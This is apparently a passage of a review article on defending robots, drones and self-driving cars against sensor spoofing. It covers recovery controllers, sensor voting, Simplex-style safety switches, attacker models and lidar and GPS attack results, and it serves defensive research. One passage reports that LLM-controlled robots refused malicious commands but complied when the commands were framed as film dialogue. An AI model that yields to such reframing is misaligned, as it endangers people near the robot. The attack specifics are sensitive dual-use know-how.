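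The researchers ran more than 18,000 missions on a simulated drone and a simulated rover. Under attacks with large, obvious errors, SpecGuard completed 92.1% of missions, finishing within 5 metres of the target, and broke rules in 13.5% of tests. It had no collisions under these attacks, even when a mission failed. Under attacks designed to avoid detection, it completed 90.4% of missions and broke rules in 14.8% of tests. When the researchers attacked GPS and the gyroscopes together, it broke rules in 24% of cases.

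SpecGuard also completed 90% of 20 missions on a real drone and all 20 on a real rover. It used an extra 15.3% of processor time on the drone and 13.7% on the rover, about twice DeLorean's overhead.

The learned controller was essential to these results. When the researchers kept the rebuilt state but returned control to the ordinary controller, the success rate fell to 45.8%. However, Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists learned control's lack of stability guarantees among four major gaps in the field. A conventional controller can come with a mathematical proof that errors will stay within certain bounds, at least if the model of the vehicle is accurate. SpecGuard has done well in tests, but test results are weaker evidence than a proof about untested situations.

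Dash and Pattabiraman's slides for the 2025 course list formal guarantees as future work, along with recovery for cameras and lidar. *ARMOR* (2025) continues the research on learned control for drones under physical attack.

### How much the trials prove

DeLorean's success rate is 93% in its own paper and about 46% in SpecGuard's. SpecGuard's tests included cities and obstacles, and allowed an error of 5 metres at the destination instead of 10. Software sensors and PID-Piper also did much worse in later methods' papers than in their own. Success rates depend heavily on the test, so a new method's rate will probably also fall when someone else designs a harder one.

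The tests of DeLorean, SpecGuard and software sensors also used artificial attacks, in which code changed the readings inside the vehicle without any real sound or radio signals. Dash and Pattabiraman give sensible reasons for this, including the risk of injury and the expertise that attack equipment requires. RAVAGE, their group's 2025 tool for generating attacks, also works in software. But a real signal may weaken as the vehicle moves away or disturb a sensor that the attacker wasn't aiming at, and software tests include such effects only if the researchers think of them.

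The most important omission is a comparison with landing. Choi and colleagues compared their method with redundant sensors, and the later studies compared theirs with other recovery methods, but none flew the same missions with an ordinary landing failsafe and counted the collisions. Such a comparison would be unfair under the usual measure of success, which counts a drone that lands safely in an empty field as a failure because it didn't reach its destination. Recovery is plausibly safer than landing in some places, but these experiments didn't test that.

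### How quickly the position drifts

Dead reckoning calculates a position from earlier data and measured movement, and its errors grow with time. Suppose a drone has rejected its spoofed GPS and can track its position only with accelerometers that have a constant error, or bias, of 0.05 metres per second squared. This error is small. Misjudging the drone's tilt by 0.3 degrees would have the same effect, because part of gravity's pull would look like sideways acceleration.

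The software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. The error therefore grows with the square of time:

position error = ½ × bias × time²

The drone's position is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds, 22.5 metres after 30 seconds and 90 metres after 60 seconds. If it can tolerate an error of 5 metres, it has about 14 seconds. Better sensors extend this time only modestly, since doubling it requires a bias four times smaller.

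Late detection shortens the time further. In one test of DeLorean, a gradually increasing attack pushed a simulated drone 3.28 metres off course. If recovery began that far off course, the drone in this example would reach the 5-metre limit in about 8 seconds.

DeLorean also has to start from data that could already be 15 seconds old. If the model that fills this gap had the same bias, it would add nearly 6 metres of error before recovery began.

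DeLorean and SpecGuard could still complete missions of several minutes because the attacks ended. In the flights the researchers describe in detail, each attack lasted between 10 and 30 seconds. For DeLorean, Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker's signals reach 200 metres. A drone flying directly over the attacker at 10 metres per second would be in range for 40 seconds, long enough to drift 40 metres in this example. An attacker who follows the drone could continue the attack for much longer.

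The other reason is that most of the attacks left some sensors working. For example, a downward-facing camera that measures movement over the ground gives the drone an independent reading of its speed. If that reading is wrong by a constant 0.1 metres per second, the position error after a minute is 6 metres instead of 90.

### What the drone can do in that time

Choi and colleagues intended recovery as a temporary measure to prevent an immediate crash and leave time for an emergency landing or for a person to take control. They cite studies in which people took 3 to 7 seconds to resume control of a highly automated vehicle, less than the 10 seconds their method usually provided.

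A few seconds could also be enough to finish a manoeuvre. The delivery robot that is 2 metres into the street needs 3.3 seconds to reach the other side. With the same bias, its position would drift by only 0.27 metres in that time, so it could still find the kerb. Avoiding the car would be harder, because these methods use the robot's commands to predict its own movements and can't predict what a driver will do. SpecGuard's tests left out attacks on lidar and radar and attacks that project false images into a camera.

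For a drone, the extra time could allow a better choice of landing place. Suppose there is a clear patch of ground 20 metres across, so the drone can aim for the centre and miss by up to 10 metres. At the same bias, it has 20 seconds to land. Descending from 30 metres at 2 metres per second takes 15 seconds, which leaves 5 to fly to the patch. At 10 metres per second, the patch can be up to 50 metres away, ignoring the time needed to slow down. An operator who wanted to rely on this would have to plan a route that always stays within 50 metres of a suitable landing place.

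Dash and Pattabiraman want the robot to complete its mission while obeying the safety rules. Their slides rank holding position and steering to a set point below completing the mission. Choi and colleagues' aim is more modest, and the evidence for it is stronger. A robot can complete a long mission under a continuing attack only if it has some trustworthy reference outside itself.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows how much such a reference helps. The drones corrected their positions using anchors, which are position references independent of the spoofed satellite signals. In 20 simulated runs with eight drones, the spoofed GPS positions drifted by 10.1 metres, while the recovered positions were wrong by 0.39 metres. The error in the recovered positions stayed roughly constant as the attack continued, whereas the error from dead reckoning would have kept growing.

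The anchors have to be trustworthy too. In another set of simulations, the error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors gave false positions, but 2.27 metres when half of them did.

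## The case for sensing and limits that one attacker cannot defeat

Stopping and recovery both begin after false readings have entered the robot. Other researchers and safety engineers prefer to design the robot so that false readings can't do much harm. If three accurate sensors outvote two spoofed ones, the robot has nothing to recover from. If a separate brake keeps a factory arm away from people, an attacker who feeds the planner false readings may ruin some parts but won't injure anyone.

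### Outvoting false sensors

Control theorists have worked out how many attacked sensors a machine can tolerate. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, assumed that an attacker controls a limited number of sensors but can make them report anything. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, expressed this tolerance as a test that designers can apply. A machine can recover its true state with up to s attacked sensors if and only if it could still work out its state after losing any 2s of its sensors.

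In the simplest case, the delivery robot has five sensors that each measure how far it has travelled along the pavement. It has actually travelled 10 metres, the measurements contain no noise, and the designer assumes that an attacker can control at most two of the sensors.

| Case | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 | Position that requires at most two false sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
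| Two false | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Three false | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

With two false sensors, the robot can rule out 14 metres because three sensors would have to be wrong for that distance to be true. With three false sensors, the same reasoning leads it to accept 14 metres, and nothing in the readings reveals the error. If the robot instead assumes that up to three sensors can be false, it can't rule out either 10 metres or 14 metres.

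The test gives the same answer. The robot can find its position from any one of these five sensors, so it can lose four and therefore tolerate two false ones. To tolerate three, it would have to be able to lose six, which is more than it has. For the same reason, no machine can be sure of its state once an attacker controls half of its sensors.

The factor of two arises because the attacker only has to make two different states look alike. Suppose that, without 2s of its sensors, a machine can't distinguish state A from state B, and that those 2s sensors are split into two equal groups. If the machine is in state A, an attacker who controls the first group can make it report the readings for state B, while the second group correctly reports state A. The machine would receive the same readings if it were in state B and the attacker controlled the second group, so no software can tell the two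 situations apart.

The reverse also holds. Two explanations that each involve at most s spoofed sensors involve at most 2s between them. All the other sensors are unspoofed under both explanations, so if those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

Most of the sensors must be truthful, but that is not always enough. If three of the robot's five sensors measure position and two measure speed, the robot can still locate itself after losing any two sensors, but not after losing all three position sensors, because a speed sensor shows how far it has moved but not where it started. It therefore tolerates one false sensor instead of two. Fawzi and colleagues proved that "almost all" linear systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below half, in the mathematical sense that exceptions are vanishingly rare among systems with randomly chosen numbers, but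 a robot with ordinary speed sensors is one of those exceptions.

Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computation. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. With five sensors there are 10 pairs to try, but with 21 sensors there are 352,716 ways to choose 10. Fawzi and colleagues therefore proposed a faster method, which minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For five direct readings of one position, this gives the median, which is 10 metres in the case with two false sensors. The average would be 11.6 metres. On some systems the faster method tolerates fewer false sensors than the best possible method.

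### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that unspoofed sensors are exactly right. Real sensors are noisy, so an attacker can still cause some error. Suppose each unspoofed sensor is accurate to within 0.5 metres, and the robot accepts any position that is within 0.5 metres of the readings from at least three of its five sensors. If at most two sensors are spoofed, at least one of those three is unspoofed. The accepted position is within 0.5 metres of that sensor's reading, which is within 0.5 metres of the truth, so the robot is wrong by at most 1 metre. This guarantee is still useful, but only if the noise has a limit and the designer knows it.

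A robot can compare five direct readings of its position without a model of how it moves. If it compares different kinds of sensor over time, for example by checking speed against changes in position, it needs an accurate model. Bulusu notes that real machines come to differ from their models, as when a new payload changes a drone's inertia. A sensor that has not been attacked can then appear to be spoofed. The 2015 paper *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* extends the definition behind the test to nonlinear systems, which include most robots, but a nonlinear model can also be wrong.

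Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. This assumption is reasonable for a hacker who has to break into each sensor, but an attacker with a laser only has to aim at a different one.

The assumption about the number of attacked sensors is the hardest to justify. Five satellite receivers on one roof count as five sensors, but one counterfeit signal can deceive all of them. A proof that holds only when at most two sensors are false does not cover that attack. Different kinds of sensor should be harder to deceive together, though only experiments can show how much harder.

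### Choosing a command that is safe either way

A robot that can't determine its position may still be able to act safely. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) studied a drone with eight measurements, two each of its position and speed in two horizontal directions. The drone could not reliably correct even one false measurement, because if its two measurements of position in one direction disagree, it can't tell which is right.

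The method works out a plausible state for each possible set of unspoofed sensors, and discards any set whose readings conflict by more than the noise allows. It then changes the drone's planned command as little as possible to make it safe for every remaining plausible state.

The method builds on an ordinary safety filter, which is software that limits how fast a robot may approach a boundary. In simplified form, its rule is:

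distance to boundary after the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × distance now

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose γ is 0.1, the drone is 0.2 metres from the boundary, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The drone may then move at most 0.02 metres closer in the next step, which limits its speed towards the boundary to 0.4 metres per second. If an attacker makes the distance appear to be 2.3 metres, the filter allows 4.6 metres per second, and the drone could cross the boundary within a single step. A filter that used both the true and the spoofed distance would still limit the drone to 0.4 metres per second.

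Tan and colleagues tested the method on a real quadcopter that had to stay inside a square 6 metres across. They altered one measurement of its position in four ways: fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, multiplying it by 0.25, or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in every case except added noise. They then switched on the secure filter, which brought the drone back inside and let it continue its route.

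The shift attack still made the drone fly more cautiously on one side of the square, because one of its plausible positions was always closer to the boundary than the drone really was. When no command is safe for every plausible position, the drone receives a command to stop, so even this design needs a failsafe.

The test was also fairly mild. The researchers made two copies of the drone's position and speed data and altered one in software. The autopilot that kept the drone level still had correct readings, which it might not have during a real attack on its gyroscopes.

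### A simple controller in reserve

Adding sensors protects the robot's estimate of its state. Another approach is to let the main controller be wrong and limit what it can do. The computer scientist Lui Sha helped to develop the best-known design of this kind, Simplex, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, describe its main parts:

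- **A complex controller** runs the machine in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody has fully verified it.
- **A simple controller** performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe.
- **A decision module**, which engineers have also verified, gives control to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave the set of states that the simple controller can handle.

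*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The simple controller doesn't have to do the whole job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority". A learned controller can propose sophisticated movements, but it can carry them out only while the safety mechanism permits. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

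The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety constraints, from recoverable ones, from which the simple controller can keep the machine in admissible states indefinitely. Suppose the delivery robot must stay on the pavement, and its simple controller can only brake. At 1.5 metres per second, with the same brakes and reaction time as before, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. If it is heading for the kerb and is 1 metre away, its state is admissible because it is still on the pavement, but not recoverable, because it will end up in the road even if it brakes immediately.

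The module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.15 metres between checks, so the module should switch when the kerb is 1.35 metres away. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, warns that engineers often confuse the two sets of states, which makes the switch happen too late.

Verifying the simple controller in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

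### When the switch relies on false readings

Simplex protects a robot against a bad controller, but its decision module still depends on an accurate measurement of the robot's position. Suppose an attacker shifts the delivery robot's measured position 2 metres away from the road. When the kerb is really 1.35 metres away, the module calculates 3.35 metres and leaves the complex controller in control. The module switches to the simple controller only when the measured distance falls to 1.35 metres, and by then the robot is already 0.65 metres into the road. The simple controller brakes as its designers verified, but the robot stops 1.85 metres past the kerb, in front of the traffic.

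Simplex doesn't address spoofed sensors because Sha and his colleagues built it to cope with faulty software. *RSimplex* extends the design to physical damage, such as a worn wheel, but assumes that "There are no sensor and actuator failures." *S3A* adds a check on how long software tasks take, which can expose malicious code. The check wouldn't expose spoofing, because the software on a spoofed robot runs normally.

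Safety filters have the same weakness. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström et al., 2026) describes a simulated attack that disabled a safety filter without triggering the alarm for abnormal readings. The filter allowed for a certain error in the estimate of the robot's state, and the attack made the actual error larger. One remedy is for the filter to allow for the largest error an attacker could cause without triggering the alarm. This restores the safety guarantee, but the robot may have to stay much farther from every boundary.

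Even that remedy requires the largest error to be finite. Stafström and colleagues considered an attacker who controls all the sensors, and proved that the error can grow without limit unless the machine naturally settles back after a disturbance. A robot's position doesn't settle back, since a robot pushed a metre to the left stays there. It therefore needs an inner control loop that stabilises it using readings the attacker can't alter.

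Al-Eryani connects the problem to the theorem about false sensors. He studied a Simplex-style switch in mobile phone networks, where the attacker's phones supply some of the measurements, but the mathematics also applies to robots with linear models. With noise-free measurements, a switch that must not override the main controller while the machine is well within its limits can guarantee safety against q false sensors only if the machine could tolerate losing any 2q sensors. Giving the switch a verified controller to fall back on does not reduce the number of uncompromised sensors it needs.

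The requirement is weaker if the switch needs less information. The delivery robot's switch needs only the robot's distance from the kerb, not its exact position along the pavement. In Al-Eryani's example network, a switch that needed the full state could tolerate one false measurement, a switch that monitored a single cell could tolerate two, and a switch that monitored only the total load could tolerate three. The gain depends on the safety condition, and for some conditions there was none.

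Protecting a few measurements completely brought a larger gain. Three trusted counters inside the base station were enough to determine the network's state, even if all six other measurements were false at once. For a robot, this suggests spending money on a few sensors that the attacker can't reach and whose readings are enough to determine whether the robot is safe. A downward-facing sensor that detects the drop at the kerb could do this for the delivery robot, if its designers can shield it.

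If the robot doesn't have enough uncompromised sensors, the switch can still act on the worst state that fits the readings. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a switch that relied on the state the attacker preferred never intervened, and the load reached 52.9 times the safe limit. A switch designed to intervene as soon as the readings became ambiguous did so at step 5. A switch that acted on the worst state that fit the readings waited until step 13, when a dangerous state had become possible, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit.

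This uses the same principle as Tan and colleagues' filter and has the same drawback. An attacker can't make the machine unsafe, but can force it to switch to the simple controller at will by making a dangerous state look plausible.

### Limits on force, speed and space

Some limits require the robot to sense very little. A metal block that prevents a joint from turning past 90 degrees works even if every sensor is false. Gears that limit a delivery robot to 1.5 metres per second also limit how hard it can hit someone, because the energy of a collision depends on the square of speed:

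energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 30-kilogram robot has about 34 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second and 375 joules at 5. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the robot's lidar, a collision at the lower speed involves about a tenth as much energy as one at the higher speed.

Factory robots have used such limits for years. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, distinguishes in its technical manual between the maximum space around a robot, a smaller restricted space, the operating space and a safeguarded space around the hazard. The safeguarded space can be protected by a fence or by a safety scanner, a laser sensor that detects people who come too close. According to iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a summary of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main international standard for industrial robots, manufacturers can limit motion by mechanical, electro-mechanical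 or software means. The standard also covers two ways of protecting people who work beside a robot.

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so the stop must be triggered when they are at least 0.89 metres apart. This works only if the scanner measures the distance correctly.

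Power and force limiting keeps the robot too weak or too slow to cause serious injury on contact. The arm doesn't have to detect the person, so an attacker who blinds the scanner hasn't defeated this limit. The arm does have to measure its own force or speed, unless its motors are weak. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that the 2025 edition adds a test for the maximum force of one class of robots and cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety.

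OSHA notes that even robots with payloads of 3 kilograms can have very dangerous uses. A force that is harmless from an empty gripper could cause a serious wound if the gripper is holding a blade.

As learned models have spread, these old protections have gained new supporters. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", including zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. He and his colleagues had used written prompts to make AI-controlled robots plan hazardous actions. Robots that rejected an openly malicious command would comply when the researchers presented it as dialogue for a film. These attacks didn't spoof any sensors, but a limit that holds when a model follows a bad instruction should also hold when the model misreads a camera image, as long as the limit doesn't rely on the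 same image.

Of Barez's two proposals, the emergency brake can work without a camera, but a zone around a person has to move with the person, so it needs a sensor to locate them. An attacker who fools that sensor can move or remove the zone. Enforcing a fixed zone, such as the area behind a line on the factory floor, requires only the arm's joint angles.

His article also gives a good example of what simple limits can't do. A robot makes the same movement when it pours boiling water into a mug as when it pours it onto a child's hand. No limit on force or speed would prevent the injury, because the danger depends on what is under the kettle. Designers can then either trust a sensor or not let the robot pour boiling water near people.

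### Keeping the safety channel separate

These parts can form an independent safety channel with its own sensor, simple logic and connection to the brakes. On the delivery robot, the kerb sensor could cut power to the wheels through a circuit that the main computer can't override. The logic might be a single comparison, which engineers can test exhaustively.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a Simplex layout, with its separate main controller and safety channel, does not by itself make the two independent, and that the safety case must examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. Shared sensors matter most for spoofing. If both use the same lidar, an attacker who hides a person from one also hides the person from the other.

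*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which is why engineers use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

A separate channel can also help a robot tolerate false readings from its other sensors. Fawzi and colleagues considered a machine with a local control loop whose sensors the attacker can't reach, for example because they are wired directly to the loop's controller. They proved that if this loop can influence every part of the machine's state, designers can tune it so that the machine tolerates the maximum number of false readings from its other sensors, with little effect on performance.

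The independent channel suits machines that are safe when they stop. A factory arm needs only a scanner, a relay and a brake, and a delivery robot on the pavement needs little more. When the delivery robot is in the road, its channel would have to detect traffic and choose between going forward and backing up, so its logic would no longer be simple. A quadcopter's channel would have to keep it in the air, which requires a second set of gyroscopes, a second flight controller and the battery power to carry them. Designers of small drones may decide that the extra weight is too much. A second set of gyroscopes of the same type would also resonate at the same frequencies as the first.

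## What an attacker must have: access, knowledge and equipment

Every design described so far depends on a limit to what the attacker can do. The voting theorem protects a robot only while most of its sensors give correct readings, and DeLorean's designers assumed that an attacker's signals reach no farther than 200 metres. Designers who overestimate the attacker add protection that the robot doesn't need, while those who underestimate the attacker may have a correct proof that doesn't apply to their robot.

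### Five kinds of access

Researchers usually assume that the attacker stays outside the machine. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), for example, the attacker can reach only the medium that the sensor uses, such as light or a magnetic field. Xiao and colleagues found that most studies rule out physical contact because it might alert the victim. These limits still allow a wide range of attackers, and a few studies also give the attacker access to the inside of the machine.

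Altering the robot's surroundings requires the least access, since anyone can leave an object at the roadside. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary mirror to hide a traffic cone from a car's lidar.

An attacker needs equipment to send a signal and a path for it to reach the sensor. A radio transmitter can affect satellite receivers over a wide area, but Zhang and colleagues note that sound attacks on motion sensors need a close, precisely aligned source. Attacks using light can work from farther away. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used a laser to make five cars disappear from a self-driving system's object detector for more than 10 seconds.

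If the target is moving, the attacker also has to keep the laser on it. An aiming error of one degree misses by 17 centimetres at 10 metres and by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept the laser on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour.

An attacker who can handle the sensor, perhaps in a factory or repair shop, can make longer-lasting changes. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes malicious circuitry that is built into a sensor and makes it respond to outside signals it would otherwise resist. The circuitry remains until someone replaces the part, while ordinary spoofing tends to work on one type of sensor and to lose its effect when the signal stops.

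The greatest level of access is to the data inside the machine. Choi and colleagues gave themselves this access when they tested their software sensors with code that altered the readings. RoboSpoof, an attack on robots run by learned models, also relies on it to replace camera frames. An attacker with this access may not need to spoof anything, because they might also be able to command the motors directly.

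These levels describe what the attacker must reach, which isn't always where the damage occurs. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack in which external electromagnetic interference corrupts data on the wires between a drone's sensors and its processor. This can affect every sensor at once, so a design that counts attacked sensors one by one doesn't cover it. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes interference that disturbs the circuits inside a lidar, even though such sensors undergo strict electromagnetic testing.

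Attackers also differ in what they know. A black-box attacker knows nothing specific about the target, a white-box attacker knows all of its hardware and software, and a grey-box attacker knows some of it. According to Xiao and colleagues, most studies assume partial knowledge, which an attacker could get by reading the documentation or studying an identical device. Full knowledge is sometimes implausible. Zhang and colleagues doubt one attack on lidar because the attacker would need the victim's lidar readings in real time.

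| Access | Knowledge of the target | Published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | None | Hiding a cone with a mirror (Yahia and colleagues) |
| Signal from a distance | None | Hiding cars from a lidar (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues) |
| Signal from a distance | Full | Creating a phantom of a chosen shape (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues) |
| Signal kept on a moving target | None | Hiding an obstacle from a fast car (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) |
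| Signal kept on a moving target | Partial | The same, against a lidar that checks its own pulses (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) |
| The sensor itself | Full, at least of the sensor | Building in a malicious circuit (*SenTrojan*) |
| Data inside the machine | Full | Altering a drone's gyroscope readings in software (Choi and colleagues) |

### Following an error to the collision

An attacker who can falsify a sensor reading must still make the false reading cause an accident. Zhang and colleagues devised a way to check whether that is possible. They draw each attack in their survey as a graph that runs from the attack, through the errors it causes inside the vehicle, to a physical consequence such as a collision. Each step has a condition, and the attack works only if at least one complete path meets all its conditions.

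The conditions mostly concern a few properties of each error. Precision is how accurately the attacker controls the error, and continuity is how reliably it persists from one frame of sensor data to the next. Distance is how far from the vehicle the error takes effect. The researchers rate these roughly, as low, medium or high (or close, medium or far), and apply rules such as:

- An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity.
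- Tracking can raise medium continuity to high, because a tracker keeps an object in memory through the frames in which it is missing.
- Prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one, because it extends an object's path into the future.
- Hard braking requires a close object.

These rules explain why a phantom vehicle in a car's lidar data is more likely to cause hard braking when it appears at medium range than when it appears close by. A nearby object should produce a dense, detailed set of points, which is difficult to fake, so the direct path from the detector to the planner usually fails at the last rule.

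The longer path, through tracking and prediction, avoids the problem. Suppose a phantom appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, and 3.5 metres to one side. If the phantom seems to drift towards the car's lane at 1.75 metres per second, the prediction module will calculate that it will reach the middle of the lane in 2 seconds, just as the car arrives. The planner then brakes hard, even though the phantom was never close to the car.

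This path makes up for the lack of close range, but the spoofing must be more continuous. If each frame succeeds independently with a probability of 90%, the chance of six successes in a row is 53%, and at 70% per frame it falls to 12%. Real frames aren't independent, and a tracker tolerates some gaps, but a striking result in a single frame may still be of little use to an attacker. The path also requires the car to give the lidar more weight than the camera when it combines their data.

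Details of the driving software can also stop an attack from working. One published attack introduces small errors in the apparent position of a parked car so that the prediction module expects the car to pull out. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, may not predict a path for an object that is barely moving, in which case the attack would have no prediction to corrupt. Researchers who connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor in the laboratory can easily leave out such a safeguard.

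Yet other simplifications may hide attacks. In trials on recorded driving data, the same team switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated it as a new object and discarded the car's history, leaving the predictor with too little data to forecast its path. Changing a vehicle's label takes less precision than hiding the vehicle.

Fifteen specialists in vehicle security checked the graphs, each reviewing one for a paper that they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated each aspect correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. This limits the graphs' usefulness to a safety engineer, because a complete path means that an attack is conceivable but doesn't give the probability that it will succeed on a particular road.

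### Why an attack may fail on the next drone

Kim and colleagues measured this more directly for drones and other small robotic vehicles. They studied six types of attack, each at two strengths. The "demonstrated" version does only what researchers had already achieved in real experiments, such as disturbing one motion sensor. The "worst-case" version ignores practical obstacles and disturbs all the sensors of that type.

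At first the researchers could reproduce only six of the 12. When they tried GPS spoofing on a real vehicle, its estimated position didn't change, because the receiver also used other satellite systems, which they hadn't imitated, and the motion sensors contradicted the false movement. The attack succeeded after they fitted a receiver that used only GPS and changed the settings to give satellite data more weight. Both conditions were common among real users, appearing together in 61% of the 30,059 logs the researchers collected.

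The team then automated the search for such conditions. Their program simulates two copies of a vehicle, one under attack and one not, and varies the conditions to find which ones determine the result. The search covers the type of vehicle, its sensors, the autopilot software and version, the flight mode, the settings and the environment. For example, a sound attack that made a drone crash did not harm a rover, which doesn't have to balance in the air. A drone with three gyroscopes soon steadied itself when the attack affected only one or two of them.

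An attack needed an average of 4.4 kinds of condition, many of which the original papers hadn't mentioned. Once the researchers met those conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked. On average, 57% of the logs came from vulnerable vehicles.

That average overstates the risk for some vehicles. All but 101 of the logs came from PX4 users, and they date from 2016 to early 2023, before PX4 added some of its current protections. In the ArduPilot logs, no vehicle met the conditions for a crash under the demonstrated version of satellite spoofing or of the sound attack, but 58% met them under worst-case satellite spoofing and 64% under the worst-case sound attack. Nobody had carried out the worst-case sound attack on a real drone, because different motion sensors resonate at different frequencies, and several sounds played together interfere.

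Attackers who knew how a vehicle was set up could choose an attack that suited it, which raised the success rate by a factor of 2.9 on average. The success rate for crashing ArduPilot vehicles rose from 21% to 75%, and the remaining quarter did not crash because their pilots were flying them manually. Keeping the design of these drones secret is largely impractical, since ArduPilot and PX4 are both open source and many PX4 users upload their logs to a public database.

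The failsafes themselves caused some of the crashes. During a sound attack, ArduPilot classified the false readings as strong physical vibration and activated its vibration failsafe, and the drone crashed. With that failsafe turned off, the drone crashed later, after another failsafe responded to an apparent GPS fault. The failsafe based on the Kalman filter's scores, which should have responded to the disturbance, activated only after the researchers disabled three other functions. Engineers who prefer to have the robot stop therefore need to test that response with spoofed readings as well as with broken sensors.

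### Newer lidars and faster cars

Drone autopilot developers told Kim and colleagues that good hardware and well-tuned filters would defeat sensor attacks, or that hardware designers should deal with them. There was stronger reason to doubt attacks on the lidars of self-driving cars, because in the earlier experiments that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reviewed, no target moved faster than 5 kilometres per hour and no attacker was more than 15 metres away. Most of the work on phantom objects also used one lidar model, the 2016 Velodyne VLP-16.

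Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine lidars, including six of a newer generation. To create a phantom of a chosen shape, the attacker has to predict exactly when the lidar will fire each pulse. A timing error puts the false point at the wrong distance:

distance error = speed of light × timing error / 2

A timing error of 10 billionths of a second moves a point by 1.5 metres. Five of the newer lidars vary their timing at random, mainly to avoid interference between neighbouring lidars, and this scatters the points of a phantom car over several metres or more. A sixth gives its pulses a recognisable signature. The researchers could create a phantom of a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, where they placed more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier studies of phantoms.

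They then used these measurements to simulate the effect on five object detectors. The phantom fooled the detectors in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but the averages fell to between 16% and 34% with it. The protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. One detector accepted 30% of the scattered phantoms after training on one public driving dataset, and all of them after training on another.

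Hiding a real object is easier than creating a false one, because the attacker only has to destroy the object's shape in the lidar data. A removal attack that doesn't need to predict the lidar's timing worked on newer lidars as well as older ones. Randomizing the timing of the lidar's pulses reduced the attack's success rate by 35% on average, and adding a signature to the pulses reduced it by 63%.

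The signature was the best defence against removal in these tests, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues soon overcame it using partial knowledge of how the lidar scans. Their improved attack removed at least 96% of the points in the area it covered. Manufacturers could use more complex signatures, but these need more laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Using the existing power for authentication instead would shorten the lidar's range.

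The same team also addressed objections about speed and distance. They built equipment that finds a lidar on an approaching car from 110 metres away and tracks it automatically. At 60 kilometres per hour, the basic removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the obstacle. The researchers give 20 metres as the car's braking distance, so the car could not stop in time if the obstacle reappeared at that point.

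In a separate test, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues let the open-source system Autoware drive a vehicle, which failed to detect a mock car and crashed into it. According to their project page, the vehicle had an older lidar and travelled on a private road at night, at only 5 kilometres per hour to avoid damage. Another experiment showed that a lidar can lose an obstacle at 60 kilometres per hour, so the attack would probably also cause a crash at that speed if the car relied on lidar alone. A car that also has cameras and radar might still detect the obstacle.

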